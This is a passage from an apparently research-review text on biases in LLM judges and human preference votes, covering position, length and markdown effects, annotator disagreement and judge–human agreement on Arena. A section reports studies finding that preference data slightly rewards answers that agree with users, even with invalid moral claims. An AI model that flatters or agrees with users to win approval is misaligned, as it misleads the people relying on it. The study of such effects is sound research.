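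In a separate paper also with the main title *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the effect by putting the same answer in both positions. The five judges he tested in 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, showed almost no preference for either position. This doesn't contradict the July audit, because a judge can declare a tie between identical answers, whereas a small effect of order is more likely to change a close choice between different answers.

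Scoring with a rubric does not entirely avoid position bias. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that LLM judges tend to prefer score options in certain positions in the rubric's list.

The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. Soumik found that this raised agreement with human votes on MT-Bench by 1 to 5 points but lowered accuracy on LLMBar, for GPT-4o from 73.4% to 62.3%. The way he scored ties explains much of the difference. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 70 pairs out of 100, wrong in both on 10, and gives conflicting verdicts on 20. If it sees each pair once in a random order, it will be right about 80 times. If it sees each pair in both orders, it will have 70 correct verdicts and 20 ties. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie counts as an error and accuracy falls to 70%. Half credit for ties would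 bring it back to 80%.

Swapping had the opposite effect on MT-Bench. People had declared ties in 24% of the sampled pairs, but four of the five judges had done so in only 3% or 4%, so the extra ties from swapping produced more matches with people's verdicts. Evaluators who only want a fair win rate can judge each pair in both orders and count a split verdict as half a win for each model, which cancels any constant advantage of going first.

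### Adding length without adding content

To measure the effect of length, researchers need a longer answer that is no better. The July audit added the same harmless padding to answers. The resulting bias score was 0.547 for the small Qwen model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Such padding separates length from quality because it cannot help the reader, but real chatbots seldom pad their answers so crudely.

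In Soumik's more realistic version, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on 50 answers without adding new facts. Each judge's bias score was the share of its verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter answers, but on 50 pairs that is a net difference of only six verdicts.

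A second set of pairs tested whether the judges could recognise useful length. Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the full answer at least 88% of the time. Llama and Gemini therefore seem to reward length whether or not it adds anything, whereas GPT-4o and Claude mainly reward it when it does. A correction designed for one judge may not suit another.

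### Changing the layout

Soumik also had Gemini write the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the simple code chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold text. He showed the judges each pair in both orders. Preference for the markdown version was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For most of these judges, layout mattered far more than length or order.

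*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, reports a larger effect for GPT-4o. The researchers collected 1,830 cases in which people unanimously disagreed with an LLM judge and looked for features that might explain the disagreement, whereas most experiments start from a list of suspected biases. They then took cases where people and the judge had agreed, rewrote answers to have one of those features and counted how many verdicts changed.

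According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists. The average across judges was 28.6%. A professional tone reversed 15.4% of verdicts on average, and technical jargon reversed 8.3%. In a separate test, changing the length reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

Markdown had little effect on GPT-4o's verdicts, but rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed many of them. Some of these reversals may be responses to content, because a list encourages extra points and can omit the reasoning that connected the original ones. Reversal rates also include verdicts that would have changed if the judge had seen the same pair again. The 39.4% reversal rate shows that GPT-4o's verdicts depend heavily on how an answer is written, but it doesn't measure the effect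 of bullet points alone.

### Correcting the verdicts

Evaluators can reduce the effect of layout by converting all answers to the same format before judging. They can also change the judge's prompt. When Soumik had judges analyse the answers step by step before choosing, the preference for markdown fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4, but it remained strong.

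A remedy can improve a judge's agreement with people without removing a bias. Combining step-by-step analysis with a rubric and swapping the order of the answers raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Asking the same judge several times helps even less. In the July audit, the majority of five verdicts from the small Qwen model was right 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a single verdict. Voting cancels errors only when they are independent, and the correlation between this model's errors was above 0.9. A judge that always favours bullet points, for example, will favour them in all five votes. Yang, Hou and Yang found that panels of different models also did less well than they would have if their errors had been independent.

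Another approach is to leave the judge alone and adjust the win rate afterwards. The best-known example is length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and three colleagues introduced in 2024. AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction fits a statistical model to the verdicts, which in simplified form is

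log-odds of a win = model effect + request effect + b × length difference

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, and b measures how strongly extra length is associated with winning. The corrected win rate is the predicted win rate when the length difference is zero. Suppose a model's log-odds of winning is 0.8, a 69% win rate, and 0.5 of that comes from the length term. Removing the length term leaves 0.3, a 57% win rate.

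This adjustment requires no new answers or verdicts. But it treats padding and useful detail alike, so it may also remove an advantage that came from more complete answers. Arena's style control applies a similar adjustment to public votes.

*Auditing the Judge* extends the idea to the biases its search found, by estimating their effects and subtracting them from the judge's preference. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 31.8% of the changes caused by bias.

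### When presentation is part of quality

Many people would object to calling all of this bias. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a list may serve a reader in a hurry better than four paragraphs. Soumik's results by topic partly support the objection. Claude chose the markdown answer in every mathematics pair but showed no overall preference in creative writing, where headings and bullet points help little.

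He tested the objection by asking two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five LLM judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. People seem to favor markdown much less than most of these judges do. The human figure could easily be off by 10 points or more with only 30 pairs and two annotators, so the comparison is convincing for a judge at 97% but not for one at 73%.

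Planting an error in one answer gives a sharper test, because even if a good layout deserves some credit, it should not make a wrong answer win. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs correct answers in plain text with wrong answers in professional formatting, including typeset equations and step headings. Another of its tests adds invented citations to the wrong answer.

Such a test also needs a baseline, because the judge may simply have missed the error. Suppose it picks the correct answer 90% of the time when both answers are plain, and 70% of the time when only the wrong one is formatted. The formatting has lowered its accuracy by 20 points. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports accuracy on unaltered pairs as well as on pairs altered to test for 12 biases. Even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remained highly susceptible to several of these biases.

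Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, applied the same logic to language. They took professionally translated multiple-choice questions and had LLM judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English. A reader might reasonably prefer an answer in the language of the question, but not if that answer is wrong.

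Researchers can also narrow the question so that presentation is irrelevant. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues asked LLM judges whether programs were correct, then changed only details such as variable names, comments and formatting. The judges' verdicts changed, which was a mistake because good comments make code easier to maintain but do not make it run correctly.

These designs cannot show how much layout should count in choosing between two correct answers to a broad question. To find out, evaluators would have to test readers, for example by timing how long people take to find the right dose in the same page of medical advice with and without headings.

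## Studies of why annotators disagree with each other and with themselves

Two annotators who read the same pair of answers often choose differently. The disagreement may be noise from people misreading answers, getting tired or guessing. Or the annotators may interpret "better" differently, since it can mean shorter to one person and more thorough to another.

Methods for training models on votes often treat disagreement as noise. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), for example, proposes a way to reduce the effect of inconsistent votes. It lists both attention and cultural background as reasons some annotators are less reliable than others. But an annotator's background, unlike a lapse of attention, may give them a good reason to prefer the other answer.

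### What divides annotators

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in two large sets of annotations. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both answers in each of 12,000 pairs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated the difference between the scores as a preference. They also restored the pairs with high disagreement that the public version of HelpSteer2 had left out.

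Annotators disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Random mistakes alone could produce figures like these. If four annotators have identical tastes but each picks the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will not be unanimous on 34% of pairs (1 − 0.9⁴ − 0.1⁴). Mistakes are a less plausible explanation when annotators strongly prefer opposite answers, as they did in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

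The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each collection and listed ten causes of the divergence. Three of the researchers then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format: lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
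| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Complexity: how much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

In one HelpSteer2 request, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The first answer was an in-character introduction as a robust and scalable server. The second showed the line where a user would type a database command, and asked what to do next. Someone who wanted to practise commands needs the second answer, while someone who wanted a playful description might prefer the first. The user didn't say which they wanted, so an annotator has to guess.

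A request in MultiPref asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer gave a 356-word numbered list of things to consider, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. The request is clear enough, and annotators differ over how long an answer they want.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The samples were small, and even with 100 pairs, the 38% for verbosity would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points. The three coders also agreed only moderately about the causes, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when agreement meant naming exactly the same set of causes.

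A more serious problem is that the list has no category for annotators who misread an answer or guessed. The "errors" category covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators may have missed or minded less than others. Two answers nearly always differ in length or layout, so a coder looking for a reasonable cause of disagreement can usually find one. The coders examined only pairs that annotators disagreed on, so their figures can't be used to tell whether such differences were less common in pairs on which everyone agreed.

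In another experiment, which didn't depend on the coders, Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict from the text which pairs would strongly divide people. Given one divisive pair and one ordinary pair, the best models rated the divisive pair as more likely to divide people about 62% of the time for MultiPref and 65% for HelpSteer2, where guessing would give 50%. The models couldn't have beaten guessing if the disagreements came only from lapses unrelated to the answers. But they could have learned to recognise answers of nearly equal quality, which would also split the vote.

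Agreement also varies with the subject of the request. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. Fleiss's kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but only 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. Differences in taste would produce this pattern, but carelessness would produce it only if the experts paid less attention to the arts.

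Annotators sometimes disagree only about whether two answers differ enough to prefer one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), annotators judged 120 pairs, and in 63% of their disagreements one person chose a tie while the other chose an answer. When both people chose an answer, their average kappa was 0.68. That is high for this kind of task, though the researchers had first removed the one annotator of six who agreed least with the others.

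LLM judges seldom detect when people disagree about which of two answers is better. When Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the MultiPref pairs, it named a winner in 73.8% of the pairs that divided people and 73.1% of those they agreed on. Naming a winner in divisive cases can penalise a model for a reasonable policy. The researchers searched WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, for the prompts most likely to divide people and checked the top 50 by hand. In six of them, a model had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that answer lost in five of the six.

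### Whether a vote reflects a preference

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions Zhang and colleagues' assumption that annotators have preferences to disagree about. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

They set three conditions for a response to reflect a preference. Annotators must share an understanding of what they are judging and hold views that stay stable over time and across contexts, and the way of asking must capture those views without distorting them. The first condition fails if "helpful" means informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The second often fails in opinion surveys. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

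Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such changes in PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations in which people scored models' answers, many of them on controversial topics. They found 44 cases in which the same person's scores for identical answers to identical prompts differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and sorted these cases into four kinds.

| Kind of response | What happened | Example, with one person's scores | Cases |
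|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no real view but gave a score anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the answer or the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
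| Genuine preference | The person had a real view that was not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

Finding only one genuine preference does not show that such preferences are rare, because the researchers selected cases with large changes and so excluded everyone whose view was stable. They also inferred the kind of response from its content, without asking the annotators. The person who gave a greeting three different scores may have been confused by the scale, which would make the variation a measurement artifact.

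A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the time, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

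Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent annotators affect the overall result. They called an annotator inconsistent if their ratings varied about as much within a theme, such as privacy, as across random prompts. They drew groups of five annotators and labelled each prompt harmful or not by majority vote. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the label for 18.6% of prompts.

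This doesn't show that the filtered labels were better. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter also removed many of the more lenient people. Some of them may have judged each prompt on its details, which would make their ratings vary within a theme. Eleven labels also changed when only the less consistent half voted, compared with 17 when only the more consistent half did, so part of the effect may come from changing who voted.

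All of these were ratings of single items, many of them about harm or values, so the percentages don't apply to votes between ordinary answers. Someone who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might still choose the friendlier of two greetings both times. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. But the conditions they describe also occur in votes between ordinary answers. The annotators in the Indian study were told only to choose the best answer and had no shared definition of quality, and a vote on two equally good recipes may be a non-attitude.

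### Asking the same person twice

Asking someone to repeat a comparison is the simplest test of whether their preference is stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten of these people returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer in 51 pairs, or 68%.

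When people judged answers to their own questions a second time, they repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". With so few pairs, that gap could be chance, and the overall rate of 68% could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 79%. The other 32% were not all reversals, because people could also declare a tie the second time. Even so, many verdicts changed although these people did not have to guess who was asking or why.

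The 68% is relevant to the dispute about noise. A person's verdicts on two occasions will match 68% of the time if they pick the answer they usually prefer 80% of the time and the occasions are independent (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes who are equally inconsistent would also match 68% of the time, close to the 67.4% agreement in the Aya evaluation and the 71.4% among experts judging research reports. Differences in taste therefore aren't needed to explain those levels of agreement, though comparing separate studies in this way is rough. Having several people judge the same pairs twice would give a firmer answer, because it would show whether they agree with themselves more than with each other.

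People may contradict themselves because their priorities change, not because they are careless. Someone might value warmth on Monday and brevity on Thursday. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking for contradictions without repeating questions, by looking for cycles in one person's choices among three answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle is a contradiction if the person is judging only which sentence is more grammatical, but it can be reasonable if they are judging which is better. The check takes little effort but is not very sensitive. Someone who guesses on all three pairs produces a cycle only a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices form one.

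Neither check can detect that annotators understand the question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "kind" will each pass both checks.

### Reading the criteria back out of votes

Researchers have also tried to infer from the votes what people were judging. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), an LLM reads a pair of answers and the verdict, then proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The researchers merge similar rules, have the LLM apply each one to many pairs, and keep the rules that most often pick the same answer as the voter. They test the final list by giving it to an LLM and asking it to predict votes it has not seen.

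To check that the rules contain real information, the researchers reversed every vote in a set from AlpacaEval. GPT-4o matched only 34% of the reversed votes without any rules, as expected of a model that shares most people's preferences, and 61% with rules extracted from other reversed votes.

In the method's results on real votes, answers with a numbered list won 73% of the time in AlpacaEval, 62% in Arena and 72% in PRISM, counting only pairs where the rule applied. Answers that were too general and vague won only about a quarter of the time in Arena and PRISM. Answers that put neutrality ahead of information won 41% of the time in Arena but 58% in PRISM, where many of the topics are controversial. People's preferences therefore seem to depend on what they are asking about.

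These rules describe the votes without necessarily giving the voters' reasons. An answer with a numbered list might win because it is more complete, and very different sets of rules can fit the same votes equally well. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, point out that a list of rules also doesn't specify what to do when the rules conflict. They applied the same rules in two ways, by giving the whole list to an LLM judge and by counting one vote per rule. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time. The LLM judge predicted 64.5% of people's choices and the vote among rules predicted 60.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. So even a good list of criteria leaves out much of what decides a vote, including how people weigh one quality against another.

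Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, instead start with a fixed list of traits. An LLM marks which answer in each pair shows a trait more, and the researchers compare those marks with the votes:

strength = kappa × share of pairs where the trait separates the answers

In 10,000 English conversations from Arena, the traits that counted most in an answer's favor were structured formatting (strength 0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness (0.11) and confidence (0.10). Admitting limits or uncertainty counted against an answer (−0.05). A trait can decide the outcome whenever it comes up and still have a low strength because it rarely does. For example, if exactly one of the two answers refuses in 5% of pairs, and that answer always loses, the strength of refusal is −0.05.

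The same researchers analysed MultiPref, one of the two collections in which Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement. Length had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for expert annotators, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. If one answer was clearly longer in every pair, 0.37 would mean that the longer one won about 68% of the time. Verbosity was also the most common cause of disagreement Zhang and colleagues found there. Both results can hold because a majority can prefer longer answers while a substantial minority prefers shorter ones. Correcting a win rate for length removes the effect of the majority's preference for longer answers, but the two groups still disagree.

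### Preference for answers that agree with the user

A voter may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether votes encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They then fitted

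P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A shows the feature more, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α measures how much that feature counts. This separates the features, so votes that truthfulness already explains do not raise the α for agreement.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the votes that were not used to fit it, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to win. The data therefore slightly favours agreeing with users, as one of many small effects.

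A good answer sometimes agrees with the user, for example when the user says that the Earth orbits the Sun. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) used an LLM grader to assess both how far each answer supported the user's claim and whether the claim was sound. The grader matched human labels about 92% of the time on test sets.

The Meta researchers measured how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. The third collection, Community Alignment, comes from annotators in five countries.

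| User's claim | Anthropic's data | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When one was more agreeable, it won about 59% of the time in both Anthropic's data and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate.

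The Arena figures only partly support that conclusion. The largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where a good answer should push back. That figure may rest on little more than 100 comparisons, so it could be off by more than 10 points. The researchers also suggest that the method of asking people matters. Arena's voters pick the answer they like to their own question, Anthropic's workers chose as if they had written the request, and Community Alignment set out to study people's values. If the method does matter, an evaluator could reduce the reward for flattery by changing who votes and what they are asked to do.

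### When averaging is a fair answer

Much of this criticism may not matter to a company that has to choose one model for everybody and wants to know which one more people will pick, whatever their reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this argument. They say that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference, and training a model on it can be reasonable.

Random votes also shrink the leading model's margin but, on average, don't change which model is ahead. Suppose 70% of voters have a real preference, and 60% of those prefer model A. If the other 30% guess, A wins 57% of the votes (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%). Guessing does make results from different groups hard to compare, because 57% from careless annotators and 60% from careful ones could reflect the same preferences.

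The defence fails if the people without a real preference all lean the same way. Suppose that 30% of voters have no real preference and always pick the longer answer, which is always model B's. If 60% of the remaining voters prefer model A, A wins only 42% of the votes (0.7 × 60%). Adding more voters would make that figure more precise but would not remove the bias.

Even that 42% is an accurate forecast of how many of the company's customers would pick A, if those customers resemble the voters and also choose the longer answer when they have no strong view. But it is much weaker evidence that B's answers are better. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

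## Studies of how well LLM judges match human votes

The case for replacing human voters with a language model began with MT-Bench in 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes, mostly from graduate students, on pairs of answers to its questions, and had GPT-4 judge the same pairs. The table shows how often two verdicts on the same pair matched for the first part of each question.

| Verdicts compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
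|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |

GPT-4 matched people slightly more often than people matched each other. The paper's headline figure of over 80% agreement covers only the pairs where both judges picked a winner. On Cohen's kappa, 85% agreement becomes about 0.70 and 66% becomes about 0.49. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks in *Reliability without Validity*. They criticise the usual practice of reporting plain agreement because it overstates how well a judge can tell answers apart.

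A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it is more consistent than they are. Suppose each person picks the more popular answer 90% of the time. Two people will then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), close to the 81% in the table, but a judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with each person 90% of the time. GPT-4's 85% is therefore a good result, but noticeably lower than what was possible.

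MT-Bench was also a fairly easy test because its six models varied widely in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of answer pairs when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% when they were very unequal. Newer judges have not clearly improved on GPT-4's agreement rate when ties are counted. The best combination Soumik found, Gemini 2.5 Flash with several corrections for bias, agreed with human votes 71.0% of the time (kappa 0.549).

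### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on the winner

Evaluators usually want a win rate or a ranking. A common defence of LLM judges is that their mistakes on individual pairs can cancel out in these results, though whether they do depends on which verdicts the judges get wrong.

Suppose people prefer model A's answer to model B's in 60 of 100 comparisons. One LLM judge reverses 30% of the human verdicts at random. Another reverses 25% of A's wins and none of B's, perhaps because A's answers are shorter and the judge favours longer answers when the choice is close.

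| | Random errors | One-sided errors |
|---|---|---|
| A's 60 wins that the judge also gives to A | 42 | 45 |
| B's 40 wins that the judge gives to A | 12 | 0 |
| Reported win rate for A | 54% | 45% |
| Agreement with people | 70% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The judge with random errors picks the right winner, although it agrees with people less often than the judge with one-sided errors. The latter picks the wrong winner despite matching GPT-4's 85% agreement with people on MT-Bench. Correcting for chance does not help, since kappa is also higher for the judge with one-sided errors.

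If w is A's true win rate, a is the share of A's wins that the judge reverses and b is the share of B's wins that it reverses, then

agreement = 1 − [w × a + (1 − w) × b]

error in the win rate = (1 − w) × b − w × a

An LLM judge can make two kinds of mistake, choosing model A when people prefer model B and the reverse. Agreement depends on the sum of the two, while the error in the win rate depends on the difference between them. High agreement limits that error, but at 85% agreement the win rate can still be off by as much as 15 points, which is more than the gap between most models worth comparing.

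More comparisons help only when a judge's errors are random. A judge that reverses 30% of verdicts at random shrinks a 10-point lead to 4 points, so confirming the lead takes about six times as many comparisons. For the judge with one-sided errors, more comparisons would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

### Five judges and 4,000 Arena votes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested both kinds of agreement on the same data. They took 4,000 comparisons in which a visitor had picked a winner, from votes that Arena collected between April and July 2025. The comparisons covered 33 pairs drawn from nine models. Five LLM judges read each request with its two answers in both orders and said which response "better serves the user's request". If a judge's two verdicts conflicted, the researchers recorded a tie. The judging cost about $157.

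Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts. They expected judges to disagree with voters on many single comparisons but to rank the models much as voters did. They measured how well the rankings matched with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Nine models make 36 pairs. They predicted a median tau above 0.8.

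| Judge | Kappa with voters | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in a different order from voters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 15 |

The median tau was 0.67, so the prediction failed. The median kappa was 0.22, far below the figures from MT-Bench, partly because of how Han and Kim scored ties. They had removed comparisons that the voter called a tie, but the judges could still call a tie, and each one counted as a mismatch. If voters chose the left and right answers about equally often, the kappas imply that when the judges named a winner, they agreed with voters between 54% (Luna) and 70% (Flash-Lite) of the time. The comparable figure for GPT-4 on MT-Bench was 85%.

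The models in the Arena data were much closer in strength than those in MT-Bench, and the voters were anonymous visitors with their own requests rather than graduate students working through a fixed set. Either difference could lower agreement, but the study can't show how much each contributed.

The two cheapest models from Google and Anthropic matched voters better than Anthropic's two larger ones. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. A judge that disagrees with Arena's voters may be the better judge. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, so its poor result may be due more to that setting than to the model.

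In this study, kappa was a useful guide to the rankings. The judges with the highest kappas also had the highest taus, and Luna was last on both. One-sided errors like those in the example with models A and B are possible, but they didn't reverse the order of the judges here. Because the study covered only five judges and nine models, it is modest evidence that kappa would be a useful guide elsewhere.

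### How many verdicts a judge needs

Han and Kim also tested how many comparisons each judge needed to identify the model that voters preferred overall. For each pair of models, they repeatedly drew random samples of 25, 50 or 100 comparisons and checked how often that model came out ahead. They looked for the smallest sample size at which it did so at least 95% of the time, using the 23 pairs in which the preferred model's win rate was 60% or more.

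Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to be reliable on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed only 25 on 15 pairs, and 50 or 100 on the other eight. So a good LLM judge can be less noisy than individual voters, as GPT-4 seems to have been on MT-Bench.

At the sample sizes tested, the other judges often failed to identify the model that people preferred. Sonnet failed on six pairs of models, Opus on eight and Luna on 16, either because the judge preferred the other model or because its preference was too close to 50% to call. One-sided errors would produce this pattern, which also fits the argument by Dorner and colleagues that a judge's bias limits how much extra verdicts can help. Someone with a fixed budget would gain more from finding a suitable judge than from collecting more verdicts.

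### What one vote per comparison cannot show

The judges tend to disagree with voters on the same comparisons. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of them. If their disagreements had been independent, that would have happened in 3.5%.

Each comparison had only one voter, so all three judges may disagree with a vote because the voter made an unusual choice, rather than because the judges share a bias. If one voter in six picks the answer most readers would consider worse, and all three judges always pick the popular answer, the judges will all disagree with the voter about 17% of the time without any bias. Han and Kim therefore describe their result as shared disagreement with the vote, not shared error.

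The researchers give two reasons for thinking that noisy votes explain much of the joint disagreement. When they pooled the votes for each pair of models, which averages out odd choices, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion. Joint disagreement was also less common when voters clearly preferred one of the two models. The researchers added both analyses after the results were in, so they are suggestive at best.

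According to Han and Kim, Arena's analysis *Self-preference of AI judges*, published on 30 September 2026, had twelve models judge 1,460 English comparisons from that year. The models agreed with each other far more often than with the human voter. Even when all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had picked that answer only 60.6% of the time.

Noisy votes or a bias shared by the judges could again explain the gap. If the unanimous choice was always the more popular answer, then 60.6% of voters prefer it, and two voters would match only about 52% of the time (0.606² + 0.394²). It is hard to believe that Arena voters would agree barely more often than chance on pairs where twelve judges all chose the same answer, unless the judges favoured something most visitors don't care about. A shared bias therefore seems likely to explain at least part of the gap. Showing each pair to ten more voters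 would settle the question, because noisy votes would average out in favour of the judges' choice, while a real difference in taste would not.

In July, Arena (2026) added AutoEval scores to its leaderboards to give new models a provisional rating before enough people have voted. The scores come from a reward model trained on millions of Arena votes. Arena reports that this model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

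The reward model predicts votes better than the LLM judges do, which suggests that voters share tastes the judges miss. If the judges always picked the answer most voters prefer, and voters departed from it only at random, no program could predict votes better than the judges. The result does not show that those tastes are good, and these are Arena's figures about its own product.

AutoEval also ranked models well. Arena trained a version on votes up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes, and when two models were more than 10 points apart, it picked the right one over 90% of the time. Han and Kim's best judges, which weren't trained on Arena votes, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.889. The two studies used different models and may have used different correlation measures, so the gap only roughly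 indicates how much the training helps.

### Confirming one judge with another

Evaluators who have no human votes often repeat a comparison with a judge model from another company. If both judges prefer the same model, the result looks more reliable, but how much more depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will be right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they will still be right only 80% of the time.

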